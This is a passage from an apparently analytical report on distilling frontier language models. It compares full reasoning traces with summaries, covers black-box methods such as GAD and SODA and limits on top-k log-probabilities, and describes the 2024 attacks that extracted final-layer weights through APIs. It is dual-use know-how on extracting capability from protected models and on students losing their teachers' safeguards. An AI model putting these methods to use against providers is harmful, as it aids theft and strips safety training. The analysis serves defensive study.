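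Extra traces help less as their number grows. Thinking Machines Lab used the same dataset for its SFT experiment, and the extrapolated line implies a gain of a little over 4 points on AIME 2024 for each doubling of the number of prompts. A customer can keep buying gains of that size for a while, but each one costs twice as much as the last.

Two other findings from Guha and colleagues are encouraging for an API customer. Collecting 16 answers to each question enlarged the dataset effectively, so a customer doesn't need a new question for every sample. QwQ-32B was also a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on some of the target benchmarks. This is another sign of the capacity gap, and it means the strongest model available, whether stolen or used through an API, may not produce the best traces for a 7-billion-parameter student.

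They also tried several ways to filter answers, including checking them for correctness, and none helped significantly. This seems to conflict with the calculation above, which suggests that filtering should improve the student's target. One explanation is that the teacher gets hard questions wrong most often, so the filter removes the most instructive problems along with the mistakes. A long trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain mostly sound reasoning. DeepSeek didn't publish students trained without the filter, so it is unclear whether its own filtering helped much.

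### Full traces against summaries

All these students learned from teachers whose reasoning traces were visible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes traces as a prime target for anyone distilling a model without permission, because they reflect how the model reaches an answer. Providers that hide traces are therefore trying to withhold the part of the text that taught R1's students the most.

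OpenAI tested how much difference hiding the reasoning makes and published the results on November 20, 2026, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), the teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest. It worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one starting model, one on the reasoning summaries that a customer would see and the other on the full traces. Finally, it gave both copies a light round of RL that rewarded correct answers.

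OpenAI gave both students two cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and similar software. The scores below are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens on a weighted count of output:

| Test and stage | Summaries | Full traces | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
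| ExploitBench, after RL | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after RL | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

The student trained on full traces did clearly better than the one trained on summaries, before and after RL. Before RL, the student trained on summaries could barely do SEC-bench Pro. After RL, it scored 80% as high as the other student on that benchmark and 73% as high on ExploitBench.

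RL improved scores more than full traces did. On both tests, the student trained on summaries scored higher after RL than the student trained on full traces had scored before it. This is consistent with the idea that a student that can already solve some problems can learn some of the missing reasoning through RL. After RL, the gap between the two students narrowed on SEC-bench Pro but widened on ExploitBench. A longer round of RL might have closed it, but would also have taken more compute.

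The result reversed when the students had fewer tokens to reason with. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 on ExploitBench after RL, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6. Raising the budget to 520,000 tokens added 8.2 points for the summary student and 22.4 for the full-trace student. The latter seems to have learned mainly how to use a very long attempt well. At a small budget, it may have run out of tokens before finishing.

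A compact student is cheap to run, but much of that saving disappears if it needs 32 times as many tokens to benefit from the full traces. For quick tasks, a customer limited to summaries might even end up with the better student.

A good summary of the teacher's reasoning can preserve most of the benefit of training on the raw traces. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) shortened the teacher's traces before training students on them, because raw traces make training expensive and teach students to be verbose. Students trained on the shortened traces kept up to 96% of the accuracy of students trained on the raw ones, and students trained on answers alone did worst.

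The summaries in OpenAI's experiment evidently preserved less than those of Griot and colleagues, who wrote theirs to help a student model learn. A provider writes its summaries for customers and has good reason to leave out details that would help a competitor. The two experiments also used very different tasks. A distiller can shorten a full trace as much as the student requires but can't recover details that a provider left out of a summary.

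OpenAI's experiment is a limited measure of what a thief gains. It used one kind of task and one starting model, and OpenAI plans to repeat it with other students and training methods. It did not include a student trained on final answers alone, which would have shown how much the summaries helped, or one trained on the teacher's logits, which would have shown whether probabilities add anything once the trace is available. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it helps to justify hiding reasoning that customers pay for. Still, a company would not invent the low-budget reversal to support its case, and the main result agrees in direction with the independent work on traces.

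### Abilities the training data barely covered

OpenAI concludes that even traces from permitted work can teach a student skills beyond that work. Its students trained on traces from a teacher performing defensive tasks, and they got better at exploiting software flaws. However, the two kinds of task are closely related, since both involve finding flaws.

More broadly, Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help someone achieve dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that a student that acquires general reasoning ability gets better at nearly every task, including those outside its training data. It also found that distillation produced significant gains in coding,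 logical reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than real campaigns had collected.

Anthropic did not publish enough detail to judge how large this effect is. The report does not identify the student models, describe the datasets or give any scores. It does not explain what "little" means, and even a few hundred biology examples among a million could matter a good deal. It also does not compare full traces with summaries or final answers, so the contribution of the reasoning text is unknown.

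The claim is still plausible, even though the imitation researchers found in 2023 that students improved little outside the tasks their data covered. A modern base model's training data already includes a lot of biology and computer security. If the model mostly lacks the ability to work through a long problem, it could learn that from maths and code and then apply it to those subjects. In that case, the transfer should be weaker for a very small student, which has learned fewer facts to reason about. R1's smallest student fits this pattern, scoring 83.9 on MATH-500 but only 33.8 on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

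Both companies also warn that the student learns the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A training set of correct solutions to harmless problems contains few refusals.

### What the weights restore

Someone who steals the weights of a model that reasons in text can save its full reasoning trace. The provider's software hides or summarises the reasoning only after the model has written it, and a thief can leave out that step. Better protection of traces in the API therefore doesn't stop the thief. OpenAI's protection improved sharply between two models released in the autumn of 2026.

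Hiding reasoning traces therefore makes stolen weights more valuable relative to API access. R1's API showed its reasoning, so downloading the weights added only logits, hidden states and parameters. When an API hides the reasoning, someone who steals the weights also gets the traces, the kind of text that did most to make R1's students good. The thief could then use DeepSeek's exact method, which doesn't require logits.

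The thief's advantage depends on what traces a customer can get elsewhere. A customer can get full traces from an open-weight model such as R1 or Qwen3, use them to teach a student to reason at length, and then fine-tune the student on a frontier model's answers. The thief's advantage is then how much better the frontier model's traces are for training than the best free ones. Guha and colleagues' results with QwQ-32B suggest that the stronger model's traces are not always better for a small student. I expect the advantage to be larger for long cybersecurity tasks, where the full traces in OpenAI's experiment added 8 to 10 points even after RL.

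The thief can also combine the traces with the logits. After fine-tuning the student on the full traces, the thief can use the stolen model to score the student's own attempts, as Qwen's larger models did for their students. A customer who sees only summaries lacks the best text for the first stage and the teacher's probabilities for the second.

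## GPT-5 as teacher: learning from the student's own answers without probabilities

To train a student model on its own answers, an API customer needs a substitute for the teacher's probabilities. Since late 2025, researchers have tried several substitutes that use only text from GPT-5 and its successors. On ordinary chat, these methods usually improve students slightly more than SFT on the teacher's answers does. In one maths test with an open-weight teacher, a text-only method beat white-box on-policy distillation by 13 points, but that test has serious weaknesses.

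### A discriminator in place of the teacher's scores

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). It trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each whole answer a score $D$. For a teacher answer $y_T$ and a student answer $y_S$ to the same prompt, it minimises

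$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This loss falls as the teacher's answer scores further above the student's. Meanwhile the student writes eight answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average, as in DeepSeek's RL for R1. The discriminator keeps training on the student's latest answers.

A theorem in Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, helps explain why this can work. The best possible discriminator gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score

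$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when training compares those answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the first term equals $\sum_t r_t$, the sum of the per-token rewards in on-policy distillation. In principle, someone with only the teacher's text can therefore recover the total reward that a thief would compute from the teacher's probabilities.

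Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the student does the reverse. The ideal scores are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for A and −1.39 for B. Once the student matches the teacher, both scores are zero.

A real discriminator has to estimate these ratios from one teacher answer per prompt, and it does not learn how the total divides among tokens. In the earlier arithmetic example, the four listed rewards add up to −3.59, nearly all from the word "add". GAD could at best assign −3.59 to the whole answer, so training would discourage the correct steps as much as the mistake.

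### Gains over ordinary fine-tuning

Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They trained each student on these answers with SFT for one epoch (one pass through the data), then with GAD for two. To test a student, they had GPT-4o answer the same test prompts and mark its own answers and the student's out of 10. The student's score is its percentage of the combined marks, so a student that scores 50 ties with GPT-4o. The table shows average scores across four sets of test prompts and includes SODA, a method explained below that needs less compute.

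| Student | Before | SFT on GPT-5's text | GAD | SODA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.4 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 49.6 | 49.5 | 51.3 | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.9 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 51.3 |

GAD beat SFT by 1.0 to 1.8 points. One point is worth about a third of a mark on a 10-mark scale if GPT-4o's answer gets 8. Human judges also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons.

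GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, averaged 50.3, lower than the 14-billion-parameter student, so this test can't measure how much of the teacher's ability on difficult problems the students have learned. On the main test set, the GAD students' answers were 13% to 38% longer than the SFT students' answers, and judges may have rewarded the extra length.

GAD's measured lead over SFT also depends on the judge. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same GPT-5 answers and three open-weight judges. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, one judge gave GAD an average lead of 1.9 points and another gave it 0.1, although both scored the same answers.

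Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, tested GAD on smaller students. GAD beat SFT by 0.5 to 0.7 points for students with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, but a 1-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse with GAD than with SFT.

### Why the discriminator is hard to train

When Ye and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it, and after about 300 steps was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Continuous updates prevented this, but the two models have to stay evenly matched. Without an initial training period for the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test set, about the same as with SFT, compared with 50.8 for full GAD.

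Ma and colleagues found that the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance six times in one run. They suspect that training it only on the student's latest answers makes it worse at detecting faults that appeared in earlier ones. Drawing half of each batch from a pool of older answers reduced the drops below chance to one and raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues found a different problem, which is that the discriminator learns to rank the teacher's answers above the student's, but the student's training depends on ranking its own answers against each other. In about 8.5% of groups of the student's answers, the scores were so close that small errors could change the ranking. Penalizing bunched scores and widening the larger differences raised the 1-billion-parameter student's score on the main test set from 42.6 to 44.7, compared with 43.0 using SFT. The original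 GAD results therefore probably understate what a customer could now achieve with the same text.

### SODA and a single snapshot of the student

*SODA* does without the discriminator. The untrained student answers every prompt once, and each of its answers forms a pair with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After SFT on the teacher's text, the student trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which minimises

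$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_S(y_T \mid x)}{p_W(y_T \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_S(y_0 \mid x)}{p_W(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_0$ is the untrained student's answer, $p_W$ is the student after SFT, and $\beta$ controls how far training can move the student from $p_W$. Minimising this loss makes the teacher's answer more likely relative to $y_0$. Training a 7-billion-parameter student this way took about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 40 for GAD.

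SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set. But the GAD and SFT scores come from Ye and colleagues' paper, and SODA used three epochs of SFT before its main stage instead of one. SODA's students always chose the most likely token, while GAD's sampled at a temperature of 0.8. These differences could account for much of SODA's average 0.9-point lead.

A comparison within the SODA experiments is more reliable. Replacing the student's own answers with those of a different small model lowered scores on the main test set by about 1 point, and replacing them with deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered scores by 1.5 to 2.2 points. The student therefore benefits specifically from learning to avoid its own faults.

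Replacing the students' old answers with fresh ones partway through training made the students worse. SODA always treats the teacher's answer as better, an assumption that becomes less reliable as the student improves. White-box distillation doesn't need that assumption, because the teacher's probabilities can favour parts of the student's answer.

### The perplexity premium

A customer can also ask the teacher to correct the student's work. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* tests this on agents that operate a web browser, with GPT-5.5 as the teacher. The student first trains on the teacher's successful attempts, then tries the tasks itself. When the student fails, GPT-5.5 looks for the first mistake and rewrites the student's reasoning, plan, notes and action at every step from there. GPT-5.5 works from the pages the student visited, so the corrections cover situations the student reaches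 on its own.

Even good corrections can be hard to learn from if the student would never phrase them that way. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, and the study defines a perplexity premium as the extra surprise per token in the teacher's correction $y^*$ compared with the student's own response $y$:

$$\Pi = -\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_i \log p_S(y^*_i \mid c^*_i) + \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \log p_S(y_i \mid c_i)$$

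The contexts $c^*_i$ and $c_i$ each contain what the student saw and the earlier tokens of the corresponding response. If the student typically assigns 80% probability to its own tokens and 20% to the teacher's, the surprise per token is 0.22 for its own and 1.61 for the teacher's, a difference of 1.39.

SFT minimises this surprise, so most of the training goes towards the wording least familiar to the student. The extra surprise was largest in the reasoning, and the actions that fixed the failures made up only a few percent of the loss. To reduce the extra surprise, the researchers showed GPT-5.5 three samples of the student's writing and asked it to imitate the style without changing its decisions. They also gave more weight to reasoning that made the corrected action more likely, and penalised large changes to how the student reasons.

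With the same training objective throughout, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student got these results:

| Source of the corrections | Style | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 takes over and finishes the task | GPT-5.5's | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 edits each step | GPT-5.5's | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5 edits each step | Student's | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 edits, then the student rewords | Student's | 25.9% |
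| Student edits its own steps | Student's | 24.3% |

The best alternative outside this table, RL on task success, reached 30.4%, and GPT-5.5 itself completed 70.9%. Changing the style alone added 8 points. This improvement takes little effort for an API customer, who can measure the premium with the student's own probabilities and reduce it with a better prompt. A thief who trains on the teacher's text faces the same premium, but white-box on-policy distillation avoids it because the student trains on its own outputs.

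The evidence is narrow. The corrections came from 15 failed attempts, the test had 103 tasks, and each success rate has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points. A 9-billion-parameter student completed 34.6% of the tasks, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter student, and on live websites every student completed fewer than 8%. The results also depended on which model wrote the corrections, since the 4-billion-parameter student reached 33.3% with Claude Opus 5's.

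### A comparison with real probabilities

None of these three methods has a published comparison with white-box on-policy distillation from the same teacher. Ye and colleagues tested GAD with an open-weight Qwen teacher, but their Llama students had a different tokenizer, which ruled out the standard white-box methods.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, made such a comparison with another text-only method. For each maths problem, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. The teacher reads all twelve and draws up 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria with weights $w_k$. It then marks each student answer without seeing where it came from. If $v_k$ is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 otherwise, the reward is

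$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An answer that meets criteria worth 17 of 22 points earns 0.77. The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the student was Qwen3-4B, and all the methods used the same problems:

| Training | Access to teacher | AIME 2024 | Average of four maths tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 24.2 | 15.6 |
| SFT | text | 26.7 | 17.3 |
| On-policy distillation | probabilities | 47.9 | 32.8 |
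| Criteria | text | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| Teacher itself | – | 76.3 | 56.5 |

The criteria method closed 74% of the average gap between student and teacher, and on-policy distillation closed 42%. On this evidence, on-policy training doesn't require the teacher's probabilities.

The result is less informative about the value of stolen weights, because a thief can also ask the teacher to mark answers, and can do so privately. A customer using this method needs 13 requests per problem, or about 220,000 for all 17,000 problems. GAD and SODA need only one teacher answer per prompt.

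Most of the benefit may also come from checking the answers for correctness. In a separate test with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the student scored 62.5 on AIME 2024 with a single overall mark for each answer, close to its 65.0 with detailed criteria. With GAD it scored only 27.5, perhaps because a discriminator can easily tell two models apart without evaluating their maths. One reward per answer can be enough if it tracks correctness. But the problems have known answers, so ordinary RL with an automatic checker might have done as well, and Hong and colleagues did not include that comparison.

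The student could also already do better than the table shows, because all the scores there are for models with reasoning mode off. With it on, the untrained student scored 70.4 on AIME 2024, higher than any trained student in the table. When GPT-5.2 taught the student in that mode, the criteria added 5 points, compared with 41 with reasoning off. Much of the 41-point gain may therefore have come from getting the student to use reasoning that Qwen had already taught it.

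The white-box baseline may also have been weak, since this student had already learned from larger Qwen3 models. In the same experiment, a variant of on-policy distillation scored lower than its developers had reported, though they had used different training data and test settings.

Hong and colleagues argue that the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to correctness. In their sample, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher average log-probability under the teacher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 35% of the time. When the teacher marked the answers instead, it gave the correct one a higher mark 90% of the time. But the test of probabilities used only the teacher's, whereas on-policy distillation compares them with the student's. It also pooled answers to different problems, so differences in difficulty could affect the result.

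A better experiment would use a student that shared the teacher's vocabulary but had not already learned from the teacher's family of models. Each copy of that student would train with a different method: SFT on extra teacher text, an improved version of GAD, SODA, teacher marking, RL with an automatic checker, or white-box on-policy distillation. Every method would get the same compute and equally careful tuning, and the tests would include coding and long agent tasks that software can check. Another copy would combine the best text-only method with the teacher's probabilities. Its lead over the best text-only student would measure how much the probabilities add for a thief, who can also use all the text-only methods.

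## OpenAI's log-probability option: partial access through an API

The text-only methods above are for APIs that return no probabilities, but some APIs return a few. Several OpenAI models can return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position in an answer, in some cases for 20 tokens. With careful handling of the missing tokens, a list of 20 preserves most of the benefit of forward KL. But OpenAI doesn't offer this option for its strongest models. The option also covers only text that the API generates, which makes on-policy distillation impractical.

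### What the option returns

A top-k option adds the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens to each token of the answer. In the shop-hours example, a customer who set k to 2 would receive "Sunday" and "Monday" at −0.70 each, which is the logarithm of 49.5%. The customer could infer that all the other tokens share the remaining 1%, but not that "blue" has all of it. Plain text would show only "Sunday", while full logits would give the probability of every token.

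OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* lists a log-probability field for text the model writes. Text the customer supplies has no such field, and the API returns reasoning tokens only in encrypted form. A customer can insert the student's answer into the conversation as if the model had written it earlier, but the API appears to treat it as a finished message. The log-probabilities then apply to the new message the model writes next.

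### Which models offer it

In late 2026, availability depended on whether the customer could turn the model's reasoning off:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Log-probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | no |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | no |

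The dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which also lists the lack of log-probabilities as one of the changes in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have. *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the settings for both GPT-6.2 models.

The maximum number of log-probabilities a customer can get per position seems to vary by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested the GPT-5 series with reasoning off. GPT-5.4 eventually accepted a request for 20 tokens per position, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini produced a server error, and GPT-5.2 failed at anything above one. Another user got 20 from the older GPT-4.1 nano, according to *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. In 2025 Google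 offered log-probabilities for some Gemini models and Anthropic did not offer them for Claude, though either company may have changed its policy since.

An OpenAI customer therefore has to choose between text from the strongest models and log-probabilities from weaker ones. Turning reasoning off also removes the reasoning trace. The customer could partly make up for this by asking the weaker model to show its working in the answer, where the log-probabilities would cover it, but that working would probably be worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden reasoning.

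### The missing probability

How much a list of 20 leaves out depends on how certain the teacher is. Suppose a teacher continues "The capital of France is" and "Her brother's name was" with these invented probabilities:

| | "The capital of France is" | "Her brother's name was" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest token | 99% | 3% |
| 20 likeliest tokens together | 99.9% | 60% |
| Missing from the list | 0.1% | 40% |
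| Probability the student learns for the likeliest token | 99.1% | 5% |

The last row follows from the training objective. Let $K$ be the set of listed tokens and $m$ their total probability under the teacher. If someone simply ignores the other tokens, the student minimises $-\sum_{a \in K} p_T(a \mid c)\log p_S(a \mid c)$. The gradient for the student's logit $z_a$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a} = \begin{cases} m\,p_S(a \mid c) - p_T(a \mid c) & \text{if } a \in K \\ m\,p_S(a \mid c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

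The gradient is zero for a listed token when $p_S = p_T/m$, so the student learns to give each of the 20 names a probability of 3%/0.6 = 5%. For an unlisted token, the gradient stays positive until the student's probability reaches zero. The student therefore learns never to write the unlisted names, which together the teacher would choose 40% of the time. Many of these errors don't average out with more text, because the list omits the least likely tokens every time.

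### How many tokens a student needs

In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues at Samsung measured the damage in pre-training. They trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They wanted to compute the teacher's probabilities once and store them, but estimated that a full set for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary.

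The table gives the student's loss on held-out text. The loss was 2.81 with no teacher and about 2.75 with the teacher's full distribution. In the "corrected" columns, the missing probability goes to the token that comes next in the text.

| Tokens kept | Loss, top-k only | Loss, corrected | Share of the full benefit, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.78 | 44% |
| 10 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 61% |
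| 20 | 2.83 | 2.76 | 73% |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 83% |
| 100 | 2.77 | 2.75 | 97% |

With 20 tokens and no correction, the student predicted text slightly worse than a student trained without a teacher. With 300 uncorrected tokens, it got only 77% of the benefit. The correction requires nothing extra and makes 20 tokens fairly useful. Spreading the missing probability evenly over the vocabulary worked badly because tokens are far from equally likely. With 50 tokens, it raised the loss to 2.85.

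The uncorrected students were also overconfident. Anshumann and colleagues measured a calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, of 4.7% for a student trained on the top 12 tokens and 0.7% for one trained on the full distribution.

Held-out loss probably makes truncation look worse than it is for ordinary use. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens, with Llama 3 8B as the teacher:

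| Training | Held-out loss | Benchmarks | Benchmarks after instruction tuning | Judge's score for written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No teacher | 2.37 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 60.2 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| 12 random tokens | 2.35 | 57.5 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 62.2 |

Although the student trained on the top 12 tokens had the worst loss, it beat the student without a teacher on benchmarks and kept about four-fifths of the full benefit after instruction tuning. However, an AI judge rated its written answers lowest. Choosing among given options mostly requires ranking them correctly, and truncation largely preserves that ranking, but writing an answer depends more on the probabilities themselves.

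### Random tokens instead of the top ones

The "12 random tokens" row shows the method that Anshumann and colleagues recommend. At each position, they draw tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, getting about 12 distinct tokens on average, and use the frequencies as the student's target. In the example with the brother's name, roughly 40% of the draws would be names outside the top 20. Any single target is rough, but the method is unbiased because the average over many positions is correct. Google used a similar method for Gemma 3, sampling 256 tokens.

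The researchers compared the resulting gradients with the gradient from the full distribution. With about 12 random tokens, the two were 4 degrees apart. With the top 12 tokens, they were 58 degrees apart, and with the top 300, they were still 30 degrees apart. With only 5 distinct tokens per position, the small students reached a loss of 2.75, the same loss as with the full distribution.

This result weakens the case for truncating probabilities to protect a model, since about 0.01% of the logits was enough for distillation. It is less relevant to comparing a thief who has the weights with an API customer, because drawing random tokens requires either the full distribution or many requests for the same position. The thief can compute the distribution once and draw from it repeatedly with little extra computation.

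But a customer already has one random draw, namely the token that the API wrote. If $y$ is that token, the customer can move the student in the direction

$$\sum_{a \in K} p_T(a \mid c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_S(a \mid c) \;+\; \mathbf{1}[y \notin K]\,\nabla_\theta \log p_S(y \mid c)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y \notin K]$ is 1 if $y$ is missing from the list and 0 otherwise. The first term uses exact probabilities for the listed tokens. The second adds an unlisted token with a weight of 1 whenever the teacher happens to write one. In the example this happens 40% of the time, so unlisted names get the right total weight on average. The expected update is the same as with full logits, and it has less noise than plain SFT.

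The formula works only if the API samples from the whole distribution at temperature 1. One user in the forum thread reports that earlier GPT-5 models always sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 98% of the probability. Another, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, suspects that OpenAI alters the log-probabilities it returns for special tokens and for tokens outside the top 20. OpenAI has not confirmed either claim, and a customer, unlike someone who has stolen the weights, can't check the returned log-probabilities against the model.

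Even a perfect reconstruction has limited value for a customer. It lets them train with forward KL on the teacher's own answers, which was seldom much better than SFT on the teacher's text in the MiniLLM and DistiLLM-2 tests. The benefit in Anshumann and colleagues' experiments came during pre-training on web pages, which OpenAI's API doesn't score. That benefit also shrank with more training. When the small students trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, held-out loss was 2.48 with or without a teacher, although the distilled students still scored 1.2 points higher on benchmarks.

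A thief can also adapt the teacher to the training text before distillation, a step Nvidia has used. With an unadapted Llama 3 8B teacher and a different collection of web pages, distillation lowered a small student's loss only from 2.99 to 2.98. After the teacher was trained on 50 billion tokens of the new text, distillation lowered the student's loss to 2.96.

### Sixteen tokens in on-policy training

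Truncation does less harm in on-policy distillation. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* compared 16 tokens per position with full logits for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and found closely matched results. Li and colleagues also used 16 by default. In their successful run, the tokens in both models' top 16 held 97% to 99% of each model's probability. Training on these shared tokens alone worked about as well as training on all 16, while training on the tokens in only one model's top 16 did clearly worse.

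So few tokens probably suffice because these students were solving maths problems, where most next tokens are easier to predict than in web text. Reverse KL probably also helps, because tokens that the student would rarely write contribute little to the loss.

Bias still matters when the number of tokens is very small. In Li and colleagues' tests, scoring only the student's most likely token made training unstable, and it was the only setting that did clearly worse. A small update can change which token ranks first, and the reward then jumps from one token to the other. Training was more stable with 4 tokens but still faltered late in the run, while with 16 or 64 it stayed smooth throughout.

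Twenty log-probabilities per position would therefore be plenty for on-policy distillation if OpenAI's API returned them for text the student wrote. The customer already has the student's top 16 tokens at each position and would get the teacher's from the API, so it could train on the tokens that appear in both lists. For a provider that wants to withhold the most useful part of white-box access, whether the API scores text that customers supply matters more than whether it returns 5 or 20 log-probabilities per position.

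### The 2024 attacks on the final layer

Log-probabilities can also reveal facts about the model itself. Two groups showed this in March 2024. Both relied on the way a language model computes its logits. The last layer multiplies the final hidden state $h$, a vector of $d$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

$V$ is typically around 100,000, while $d$ is a few thousand. The logits therefore contain far fewer independent numbers than they appear to.

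Take a model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Suppose its logits are $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_1+h_2$ and $2h_1-h_2$. For every prompt, the third logit equals the sum of the first two, and the fourth equals twice the first minus the second. Someone who saw enough outputs would notice that two numbers always determine the other two, and would conclude that the hidden state has a width of 2. The fixed relations between the logits also reveal $W$, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $A$,

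$$Wh = (WA^{-1})(Ah)$$

so the outputs can't distinguish $W$ from $WA^{-1}$.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this with commercial APIs in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden states, which they withheld at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering that model's final matrix would cost less than $2,000.

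Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They put the cost at under $1,000. Open-weight models of that width often have about 7 billion parameters, although a mixture-of-experts model could have many more.

The APIs returned only a few log-probabilities per position, but they also let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Combining the two features exposed far more than either did alone. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder, but log-probabilities remained available on many models.

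The attack recovered very little of what each model can do. The final matrix only converts the hidden state into token scores. The earlier layers read the prompt and compute the hidden state, so nobody can generate text from the final matrix alone. The matrix is also a tiny share of a large model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens and a hidden state of 7,168 numbers, so its final matrix has about 930 million parameters, or 0.14% of the model's 671 billion.

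It would not help much with distillation either. Knowing the matrix would let a customer compute a full set of logits from a few thousand of them, but an ordinary request returns at most about 20. From full logits, the customer could also work out the teacher's last hidden state in the unknown coordinates, but matching hidden states added little to matching logits in the Minitron experiments. The attack was more valuable as a way to learn about a competitor's design, and as a warning that an API can reveal information its provider didn't intend to disclose.

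### The case for offering log-probabilities

Most customers who ask for log-probabilities probably aren't interested in distillation. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a forum user describes using them to measure confidence when a model sorts items into categories. Software can accept a label the model gives a 99% probability and send one at 55% to a person to check. Microsoft documents the same use for speech transcription. Developers can also use log-probabilities to see whether a small change in a prompt nearly altered the answer. Outside researchers can use them to make some measurements with far fewer requests, since estimating a 1% probability by repeated sampling takes thousands. Finlayson and colleagues argued that the leak they found was partly beneficial because it lets customers detect unannounced changes to a model.

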